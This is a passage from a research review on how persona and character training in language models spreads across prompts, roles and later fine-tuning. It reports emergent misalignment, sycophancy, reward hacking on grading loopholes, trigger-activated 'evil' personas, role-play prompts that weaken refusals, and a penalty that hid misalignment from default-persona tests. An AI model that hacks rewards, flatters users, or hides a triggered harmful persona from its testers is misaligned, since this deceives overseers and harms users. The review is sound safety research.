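| 98% | 79% | 60% |

A lower slope isn't always safer, as the first row shows. With equal intercepts, the two lines cross at 50%, and below that point training the last layers leads to more unsafe DIY advice. In practice the intercepts can differ, so Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pairs of actual models whose rates in the training subject were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 points. But where both models showed the unsafe persona at least half the time in the training subject, the median reduction was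 28 points. Training only the last layers therefore helps mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well.

Other common ways of restraining fine-tuning made little difference to the slope. They reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less.

The formula fits the data well. In all 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, R² was at least 0.9 (1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no better than guessing the average). Predicting results for a new model is harder. When the researchers fitted the formula to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

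The starting model accounts for some of these misses. For example, the slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. A developer who wants a reliable forecast would need to measure the spread in the model they plan to use.

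Sycophancy was nearly as common in other subjects as in the training subject, whether the researchers trained the first layers or the last ones. For example, if a model trained on legal questions flattered users in 70% of its legal answers, it would do so in roughly 70% of its financial ones. One possible reason is that the questions look alike. In the training examples that Mukherjee and colleagues print, a user gives his name and then states a mistaken belief, about law in one case and medicine in the other. The model may be responding to this pattern when it appears in a new subject, much as Dubiński and colleagues' models responded to familiar formats.

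The percentages also depend on how "unsafe" is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues' judge model labelled 25.4% of a large set of answers unsafe, but only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the stricter criteria from the insecure-code research. This makes the underlying rates hard to compare across studies. Training the last layers still gave a lower slope under the stricter criteria, so the finding about layers doesn't depend on a single judge.

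### Ninety-five models with one character each

The personas in these experiments were simple patterns, such as flattery or bad advice. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead used recognizable characters, including Po from *Kung Fu Panda* and Freddy Krueger from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*. The researchers fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on one character. Because no copy learned to switch between characters, the results cannot show what happens when one model learns many.

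The training made the models better at their roles but less safe. Their average role-play score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, rose from 19.62 to 27.32. Their average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

Refusal rates fell most in the models trained on villains. The model trained on Freddy Krueger refused 23.5% of harmful requests and the one trained on Gaston, from *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for the Stephen Hawking model and 94.0% for the Queen Catherine model. This fits the idea that a model learns a character's traits together, since a model that learns to talk like Freddy Krueger also becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

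However, the character is probably not responsible for the whole decline. Zhao, Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data also weakened models' safety. A copy trained on the same number of answers in the model's ordinary voice would be a useful comparison. Without it, the large gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is better evidence about the effect of character than the average decline.

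To keep the role-play without losing so many refusals, Zhao, Hu and colleagues developed a method called SaRFT, short for Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning. It first looks for training examples that are likely to weaken safety. For a question x and an answer y, it calculates two scores:

s_role = log [P(y | x, role prompt) / P(y | x, no system prompt)]

s_unsafe = log [P(y | x, role prompt with unsafe instructions) / P(y | x, no system prompt)]

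SaRFT flags an example if adding unsafe instructions to the character description makes the model more likely to give that example's answer. It flagged 41.3% of Gaston's examples but only 19.7% of Stephen Hawking's. Gaston's flagged answers tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than his others.

The model then trains on all the examples, with an added penalty on the flagged ones:

total loss = role-play loss + λ × divergence from the original model on flagged examples

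The penalty grows as the model's answers to the flagged questions move away from the original model's, and λ sets its strength. This way, the model can learn Gaston's boasting while staying closer to its old behaviour on questions where his character seems most likely to weaken its safety.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues tested the method on ten characters and three models. Each cell in the next table shows the role-play score, then the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests.

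| Model | Before role training | Ordinary role training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.50 / 95.1% | 26.62 / 73.0% | 26.91 / 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.84 / 94.3% | 26.44 / 81.3% | 26.33 / 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.91 / 98.1% | 28.58 / 91.4% | 28.69 / 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in every model and barely lowered the role-play score, but it didn't restore the original level of safety. Llama's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also remained below its original level, at 62.5% compared with 78.8%.

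The choice of examples accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama's refusal rate still rose from 73.0% to 82.9%. Choosing the examples with SaRFT added another 4.2 points. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit just by keeping some of the model's answers close to the original, although the random version had a lower role-play score.

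These results show that a model can become better at a role while losing less safety than it would with ordinary training, but the two goals can still conflict. An alternative method, which adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, kept Llama's refusal rate at 94.5% but preserved less than half of the improvement in role-play. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the trade-off may be different in larger ones.

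### Learning a character or learning wrong answers

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn false beliefs about medicine, or it could learn the character of someone who gives bad advice. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They asked GPT-5 to answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently invented facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers and, for comparison, trained other copies on incorrect advice written without any such character.

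Training on the evil character produced much more misalignment than training on the incorrect advice, which had almost no effect. It also barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while the incorrect advice lowered them. Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a lasting change in character, and that false knowledge alone doesn't explain it.

Su and colleagues' comparison is weaker because the instructions for the evil data asked for "overt malice". The models practised openly malicious answers and then gave more of them, which is less surprising than malice after training on code with hidden flaws. The near-zero result for incorrect advice also contrasts with research summarized by Betley and colleagues, where training on data such as bad medical advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned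 only if it showed a clear intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, which may explain part of the difference. Their results show that the effects of training on an explicit character can spread strongly, but they don't rule out that the effects of training on wrong answers can spread too.

The learned characters also made the models easier to misuse. Su and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into prompts that matched each character's outlook, and counted a request as successful only when the model supplied usable instructions or code.

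| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after character training | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after character training | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The result for the sycophantic character matters most for ordinary chatbots. This character has no wish to hurt anyone, yet both models gave usable harmful help about half the time when the prompt suited it.

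A character can also stay hidden until a prompt triggers it. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger, such as the words "persona: evil", and 500 normal answers without it. Without the trigger, the evil version of Llama refused 95% of harmful requests. With the trigger and a matching prompt, it gave usable harmful help 89% of the time. When a model gave more malicious answers, its activations also lay further along a direction associated with evil, but this correlation doesn't show that the direction caused the answers.

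### What carries over to a benign default persona

The default persona of a chat model is supposed to be helpful and honest, unlike the characters trained in these experiments, so the control groups are the closest comparison. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, GPT-4o became misaligned. Sequences from a model instructed to be a helpful assistant produced little or no misalignment. Training on secure code or on popular tastes in art had no harmful effect either. Training on a benign character therefore doesn't seem to make a model harmful by itself. But these models already had a benign default, so further benign training would not have changed them much.

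Good behaviour can spread too. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to answer truthfully in one area made it more accurate in others. They also trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Its performance in the training domain again predicted its performance elsewhere, and the slope of this relationship was lower when they trained later layers. The relationship therefore extends beyond harmful personas, and a developer can reasonably expect helpfulness learned on many subjects to extend to a few that the training missed.

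A pleasant character's faults can spread just as easily. In Su and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy appeared much more strongly outside the training subject than evil did. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that sycophancy spreads almost completely. A developer is unlikely to train a default persona to be evil, but might well reward it for agreeing with people. Research on warmth training has also found that friendlier models can be more sycophantic.

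It is less certain that good behaviour also spreads to new roles. If a harmful trait can stay attached to the prompts used in training, a good one might too, so a model trained to be honest may be honest mainly in its default persona. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) offers some evidence for this concern. In standard inoculation, every training example has the same system prompt, including the clean examples that contain only behaviour the developer wants. Giving the clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts instead helped models keep the wanted traits and reduced the leakage of unwanted ones. The experiment varied prompts rather than characters, but it suggests that good behaviour carries over better when a model is trained on it in more than one setting.

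The Queen Catherine model, however, still refused 94% of harmful requests after training moved it towards the voice of a queen, which is very different from a chatbot's. A model can therefore keep refusing harmful requests after a large change of voice, at least when the new character isn't a villain.

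## Whether a trained character survives new roles, new tasks and further training

Developers usually train a chat model's default persona with one system prompt or none, but customers run the model under thousands of others. Zhao and colleagues proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model to explain how much of the training carries over to other prompts. They taught the same habits to two small models under many different system prompts, then counted how often each habit appeared under the other prompts.

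### A shared default and many local personas

In the Persona Hierarchy Model, a chat model has personas at two levels. The default persona influences the model's answers under every system prompt, and particular prompts add local personas, such as an angel or a merchant. If a training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training should change the default itself, and the new behaviour should spread to other prompts. If the persona is more distant, training should mostly change that persona, and the behaviour should stay with it.

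Zhao and colleagues first showed that default behaviour can persist under a prompt that opposes it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, raising its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%, still above the original 0%. The models replied only "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", so these rates measure how often they agreed to help, not how much harmful detail a full answer would contain.

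The main experiment covered four habits:

- mentioning goblins
- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- sycophancy, measured by how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem

For each habit, the researchers fine-tuned 15 copies of Qwen3-4B and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each under a different system prompt, for a total of 120 models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", roles such as secretary, journalist, amnesiac and homunculus, and a string of random characters. The researchers tested every copy on new questions under its own training prompt and under the others, leaving out any prompt that explicitly asked for the habit.

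To measure how far each prompt took the model from its default, they ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model before fine-tuning. They averaged the activations at the last token of the input and compared the result with the average for no system prompt:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the two averages

They compared this distance with each habit's narrowness score (its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others). Habits tended to stay more confined to their training prompt the further that prompt was from the default, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity to the default, but the measurements are of distance. The relationship was stronger for some habits than others, and the researchers recommend using distance only to rank prompts, because it can't be used to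 predict how far a particular habit will spread.

The researchers also looked for the two levels inside the model. A short marker opens the assistant's turn in every conversation and is the same under every system prompt. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, either at this marker or at the system prompt, and measured how much of the habit disappeared. Habits that had spread widely depended more on the marker, while narrow ones depended more on the system prompt. In a copy of Qwen that had learned reward hacking as "a helpful assistant", restoring the original activations at the marker in a single layer reduced the hacking from 72% to 46%. The shared marker therefore seems to carry the behaviour that spreads, as the hypothesis predicts.

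### What training under the default prompt does

The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts that behaviour trained under the default prompt alone will also appear in roles the training never included. It also predicts that anything the language model later learns in one role will spread more easily to others. Zhao and colleagues tested both predictions by training some models under the default prompt, some under a role prompt, and some under the default prompt and then a role prompt. Each cell in the table gives the habit's rate under the role prompt, then its average rate under other prompts.

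| Training | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% / 46.4% | 60.5% / 52.3% | 74.2% / 64.5% |
| Role prompt only | 63.8% / 0.4% | 67.1% / 46.1% | 78.0% / 27.0% |
| Default, then role | 72.8% / 68.0% | 77.5% / 70.8% | 76.8% / 71.0% |

The first row supports the first prediction. Models that learned about goblins only under the default prompt mentioned them in 40.2% of answers when given a role they had never trained in.

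The last row is weaker evidence for the second prediction, because the first stage had already taught these models the same habit. Teaching a different habit in each stage is a better test. When the researchers taught the goblin habit under the default prompt and then sycophancy under a role prompt, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. The first stage had also moved the role prompts' activations closer to those of the default prompt.

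In a further experiment, they moved one role closer to the default. The role was a playful AI mentor, described in a system prompt much like the one behind OpenAI's goblins. With this prompt in place, they trained Qwen to respond to 8,000 passages of web text as it would with no system prompt. When they then trained the mentor to reward hack, the narrowness score was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the extra stage. Training the mentor to answer like an angel, an amnesiac or a competitor also reduced the score, but only to between 7.4 and 11.6.

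These findings mostly concern risk. A company that trains its tutor under the default prompt can expect both good and bad habits to carry over to the pirate role. The evidence on difficulty is only indirect. Default training drew other personas towards the default, which might make them less distinct, but the researchers did not score how well the models played them.

### Keeping the default fixed

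If changes to the shared default cause habits to spread, then preventing those changes should contain them. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to fine-tuning:

total loss = task loss under the training prompt + divergence from the original model under the default prompt

In one experiment, Qwen was trained to reward hack as "a helpful assistant". Without a penalty on the default prompt, it cheated at almost the same rate under the training prompt (69.0%) and the other prompts (69.5%). With the penalty, it cheated at a rate of 74.2% under the training prompt and 10.7% under the others. The penalty applied only to the default prompt but also reduced cheating in roles such as a noir detective and a merchant, which is good evidence that these roles share something with the default.

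The penalty was even more effective in reinforcement learning, where the model tries its own solutions and training rewards the successful ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole in the grading. After ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that prohibited cheating. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, and the model still solved 43% to 45% of the problems, about as many as after ordinary training. A standard penalty, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but prevented most of the improvement in accuracy.

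The same technique could also hide misalignment outside the default persona. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same session number in the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the session number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. A developer who tested only the default persona would have seen little misalignment, so a stable default doesn't guarantee that the model's other personas are safe. Dubiński and colleagues found similar conditional misalignment after inoculation.

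### Training a whole character

A default persona is a whole character, which is broader than a single habit such as mentioning goblins or taking shortcuts. Because companies have published little about how they train their models' characters, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built and released their own method in *Open Character Training*. They used it to train each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to adopt 11 different characters. Seven are defined mainly by their manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, mathematical and poetic. The other four are a flatterer, a loving character, one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

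Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that character training refines "one very narrow personality", whereas some datasets use thousands of personas to make training more varied. These models are therefore a useful stand-in for commercial models with a single default persona.

The researchers begin the three-step method by writing a constitution of about ten first-person statements for the character. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease gently.

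The next step is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, is given the constitution and answers a set of questions in character, while the smaller model answers the same questions as it normally would. Direct preference optimization then trains the smaller model to favor the in-character answers over its own.

In the last step, introspection, the partly trained model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as letters to its earlier self and encyclopedia-style biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. In one text, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then fine-tune the model on these texts and conversations.

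The constitution guides the writing of this material, but the researchers remove the constitution before training. The model therefore learns to show the character without being told to, so the character becomes its new default persona.

### Asking the model to break character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether this training produced more than role-play. They gave each model 500 ordinary requests and added one of eight instructions to stop role-playing, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. They repeated the test on models that got their character from a system prompt or from steering.

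System prompts were particularly brittle, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average, and its full method did better than distillation alone.

In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual voice, and the character-trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines how many of a character's answers it found with how often its labels were right.

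| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Qwen has the lowest score in both rows. Lambert writes that some models, including Qwen, have more rigid built-in personalities that are harder to edit out. This suggests that a strong default can make a new character harder to train, although the three models differ in many other ways.

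High scores on the first test are not always desirable. Some of the eight instructions ask for the model's real identity, and a model trained to be sarcastic by default answers them correctly by staying sarcastic. Others only ask for a neutral tone, or for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A student who has just failed an exam might reasonably ask a sarcastic tutor for a neutral tone, and a tutor that kept joking would be ignoring a legitimate request. Maiya and colleagues average the results over all eight instructions, so a model's score rises both when it rightly keeps its character and when it ignores a legitimate request to change its tone.

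A better way to tell them apart is to give a character-trained model a different character to play. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, describes such an experiment with the released Qwen models. The researchers ran the loving, sarcastic and misaligned versions with each of the three characters' constitutions as the system prompt, making nine combinations. Other models compared the answers to a set of moral dilemmas and rated how strongly each combination showed each trait. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings came from the training and how much from the prompt.

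| Trait rated | Due to trained character | Due to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The first and third rows are good news for safety. The loving model stayed loving whatever the prompt, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's sarcastic and misaligned traits. The preprint suggests that Qwen favours good characters because of its original training as a helpful assistant, or because of its pre-training.

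The sarcasm row shows that in the character-trained models, training affected how sarcastic the answers were much more than the prompt did. Users can legitimately request sarcasm, and a system prompt was highly effective at producing it in the ordinary Qwen model, so a strongly trained character probably does make some harmless roles harder to play. However, the exact shares depend on which three characters the researchers chose, and nobody rated how convincing the performances were.

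Character training can also affect what a model treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical characters such as Darwin, who held some beliefs that science has since rejected. They started a conversation in which the model had already made a false claim, such as that a substance called the ether carries light. They then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

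| Llama 3.3 70B, playing a historical character | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it later |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |

The change inside the model was smaller. The researchers measured it on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the character's false beliefs by 0.05, and character training moved them by 0.124. By comparison, emergent misalignment moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

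These models had the character's system prompt during the test, so the results don't show that the false beliefs persist outside the role. They do show that a character can be robust in an unhelpful way, and the training that keeps a model's values stable may also preserve its character's mistakes. A role prompt alone had a shallower effect. Llama adopted the historical identity in every answer to questions about who it was, but its internal representation of the facts barely changed. That is probably better for a tutor playing a pirate, which still needs to teach correct facts.

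One useful test is whether a model can still answer honestly when asked to leave a role. *Personascope*, a 2026 evaluation, asks a model in character to step out of the role and say which language model it really is. It scores this separately from how well the model keeps the character's voice, so a model can get credit both for playing a convincing pirate and for answering honestly about being an AI.

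### From conversation to tool use

Maiya and colleagues tested their characters only in chat. Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested whether the trained characters persist when the models work as agents. It used the same models and classifiers, and ten of the 11 characters. The misaligned character was left out because access to it is restricted.

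In chat, the experiment closely reproduced the original results, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The same models then worked through a task with a long system prompt, a list of tools and simulated results, which ended with writing an email. When the classifier read only the text of these emails, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. These scores were still well above chance (about 0.09) and above the 0.18 to 0.26 for models that had only been through distillation. The size of the drop varied greatly between characters.

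The email format could also have caused some of the loss, so a further test removed the agent instructions from the system prompt and just asked the model to draft the email. Most of the loss came from the tool-use setting and a smaller part from the email format.

These numbers are uncertain for two reasons. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it might miss a character that is expressed differently in an email. A milder email can also be a sign of good judgement, since a sarcastic person would normally tone down the sarcasm when writing to a stranger at work. But the models weren't told to tone anything down, and the fall was large in all three.

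The experiment measured only the model's manner, so it doesn't show that honesty or refusals would fade in the same way, but it gives developers a reason to check whether they do. A company that trains its AI tutor to be honest using only chat conversations can't assume the tutor will be equally honest when it emails a parent.

### Further training on harmful data

A trained character also has to survive further fine-tuning, since many companies adapt a finished model to their own data. *Context Awareness* (2026) reports fine-tuning the character-trained models on harmful data of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, namely risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. A judge model then scored their answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment, and scores of 30 or below counted as critically misaligned.

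Without character training, Qwen 2.5 7B gave critically misaligned answers 7.0% of the time. All the character-trained versions had lower rates, from 4.4% for the humorous character to 6.0% for the misaligned one. The sycophantic version was at 4.8% and the sarcastic one at 5.3%.

The characters differed far more in Llama 3.1 8B. The loving character and the one devoted to human flourishing each gave no critically misaligned answers in 1,200 attempts. The sarcastic character gave such answers 17.2% of the time, and its average alignment score was 65.9, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training.

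Sarcasm may have done badly because a sarcastic character might give terrible advice as a joke. Under the persona selection model, the harmful examples would fit that character well and push it further in the same direction. Llama's worst answers support this explanation because they were full of stock sneers, but Qwen's worst answers often weren't sarcastic.

In *Side Effects of Character Training*, training Qwen, too, to be sarcastic made it less safe, even without any harmful data. Its misalignment rating rose by 140 points on a chess-style scale, compared with 115 points for the model trained to be misaligned. Giving the ordinary model a sarcastic system prompt had no such effect. Training Qwen on any character except goodness (also called flourishing), even the loving one, lowered its goodness rating. Fine-tuning a model to adopt an apparently harmless manner can therefore weaken its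 values.

*Context Awareness* proposes that character training teaches a model to tell different kinds of message apart, so that it treats a harmful example as local information and not as a guide to who it should be. The paper tests new constitutions written to strengthen this ability. The best one combined it with good values and had a critical rate of 3.8%, but that came from only about 240 answers, too few to distinguish it from the humorous character's 4.4%. A constitution that taught only this ability had a rate of 7.9%, slightly worse than no character training.

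A simpler explanation is that any extra training makes a model harder to change afterwards. The experiment didn't test this, because it had no comparison model with the same amount of neutral training. The result for the misaligned character is also hard to interpret. Its advantage over untrained Qwen is 12 answers in 1,200, and it is meant to hide its malice under its constitution. In a small check before the harmful fine-tuning, it scored 98.1 out of 100 for alignment, so the test evidently doesn't detect the kind of harm it learned.

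The write-up also describes its data inconsistently. Its methods section describes training every model on insecure code and using the other three subjects for testing, while its results section describes separate models trained on each subject. The second description fits the reported results better. Even so, the large gap between Llama's loving and sarcastic characters is hard to attribute to extra training alone, because both went through the same procedure. The choice of default persona seems to affect how later fine-tuning can change it.

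### Refusals that fail in a role

A small observational study of models from the French company Mistral suggests that a core commitment, refusing harmful requests, can depend almost entirely on the default persona. Two models that Mistral released in March and May 2026 refused 93% to 97% of 30 harmful requests from a standard test when each request came on its own, about as many as comparable models from other developers.

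The study then repeated the requests with a short instruction to answer as a named character. It scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

| | Request alone | Request with a character |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's two newest models | 0.03 to 0.04 | about 0.5 |
| Models of 8 to 26 billion parameters from other developers | low | about 0.04 on average |

The effect was largest for villains, but well-known heroes also raised the scores. Because the study included heroes, its results partly separate the effect of leaving the default persona from the effect of playing someone evil, which attacks that use only villains cannot do. In these models, leaving the default persona seems to have been enough to weaken refusals, although the size of the effect also depended on the character.

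Each model received only 30 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain. Mistral's models also differ from the others in many ways, so the study can't show which part of their training is responsible. The instruction that the other developers' models resisted was simple, and the attacks that Lu and colleagues used succeeded far more often against models from some of the same families. The comparison still shows that this degree of weakness is avoidable. Mistral's older small model refused only 77% of the requests when it had no character to play, so the company had improved its models' default behaviour without making them any safer in a role.

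### Where trained behaviour carries over

The evidence for transfer is strongest when prompts neither request nor forbid the trained behaviour. Habits that Qwen and Llama learned under the default prompt appeared in many unfamiliar roles, and Su and colleagues found that their trained characters remained visible under benign and barely related prompts. Transfer is much less predictable when the prompt opposes the behaviour. Reward hacking continued despite an explicit prohibition and the loving character persisted under hostile prompts, but opposing prompts often suppressed the misaligned character, and Mistral's refusals failed under an ordinary role. Moving from chat to tool use erased much of the trained manner in every model tested.

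If the tutoring company trains a cheerful manner under the default prompt, the pirate will probably be cheerful too, without further work. The company needs to test refusals separately in the pirate role, and again once the pirate can send emails. Strengthening the tutor's character may help it withstand bad prompts and bad data, but the sarcasm results suggest it may also make a convincing pirate harder to get.

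## How assigned roles change a model's judgments, before and after narrow fine-tuning

Researchers ask a model to play many characters and have each one answer the same questionnaire several times. The answers can show whether a tutor playing a pirate has opinions of its own as the pirate, and whether it gives the same opinion when asked again. A refusal test can show only whether it still declines dangerous requests.

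### Susceptibility and robustness

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 30-question survey with which psychologists study people's moral views. It has six questions each on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each answer is a rating from 0 to 5, either of how relevant a consideration is to judging right and wrong or of how strongly the respondent agrees with a statement.

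The researchers defined two measures. Susceptibility is how much the average answers differ between personas, and robustness is how repeatable the answers are within one persona. In this invented example, three personas each rate the importance of respecting authority four times:

| Persona (invented) | Four answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
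| Teacher | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| DJ | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The three averages have a standard deviation of 1.22, which is the susceptibility for this question. Within each persona the standard deviations are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0.33 on average, and robustness is 1 divided by that number, which gives 3. For a whole questionnaire, if μ is the average of one persona's answers to one question and σ is their standard deviation, the formulas are:

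susceptibility = mean over questions of (standard deviation of μ across personas)

robustness = 1 / (mean of σ over all personas and questions)

Neither measure shows how well the model plays a role. Susceptibility would still be 1.22 if the DJ revered authority and the veteran dismissed it. Low robustness does point to trouble playing the role, because a character whose convictions change from one answer to the next isn't convincing. But neither measure shows whether the model has become more willing to cause harm.

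Robustness also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Robustness rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero, where the model always gives its most likely answer. Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which leaves little randomness.

### Fifteen models and 100 characters

The 100 personas were mostly ordinary people, such as a jazz pianist, an injured factory worker and a sceptical pastor. Each model answered every question ten times in every role, giving 30,000 answers in total.

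| Family (number of models) | Robustness | Average variation within a persona, in rating points | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (2) | 92 to 108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 (2) | 10 to 28 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.81 to 1.04 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (5) | 10 to 14 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Llama 4 (2) | 4.4 to 4.6 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 (2) | 3.3 to 4.1 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
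| Grok 4 (2) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size made no consistent difference. The most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least, and the differences in susceptibility between families could have been due to chance (p = 0.137).

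Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility. Companies pre-train their models on much of the same text but post-train them differently, so a quality that varies greatly between companies probably comes from post-training.

This is plausible, but the data can't establish it, because models in the same family usually share much of their pre-training text and technical design as well as their post-training, and all 15 models had already been through both pre-training and post-training. The study could also easily have missed a real difference in susceptibility between families. Family accounted for 54% of the variation, but with 15 models in six families, chance alone would produce about 36% on average. Susceptibility might also vary little because every company trains its models to follow role prompts.

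A better test is to compare base models with their post-trained versions. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) did this for seven families, using 141 known differences between groups of people. It measured how often a model's personas differed in the same direction as the human groups. The base models matched 53.5% to 69.9% of the differences. Post-training clearly changed this figure only in Llama 3.1, where it rose by 16 points. This somewhat supports the idea that pre-training shapes how personas affect a model's answers, although the changes in the other six families were too uncertain to rule out an effect of post-training. The comparison doesn't cover robustness.

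The Claude results also show that a carefully trained default persona is compatible with stable and varied role-play. Anthropic gives Claude a detailed character, yet Claude's answers changed between personas about as much as those of most other models, and were by far the most consistent within each persona. Across all 15 models, robustness and susceptibility were almost unrelated (correlation −0.03). Costa and colleagues conjecture that Claude benefits from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles, because this gives it practice in reasoning about different values. They did not test this explanation.

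### Adopting a role without adopting its values

A model can speak as a character without acting on the character's values. In *Personascope*, the evaluation that asks a model to step out of its role, Berczi, Kim and colleagues score the two separately, each from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth combines how readily a model claims to be the character with how well it maintains that claim under pressure. Value drift is based mostly on refusals and answers to moral questions, and it rises only when the model moves towards harmful behaviour.

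The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a trigger | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

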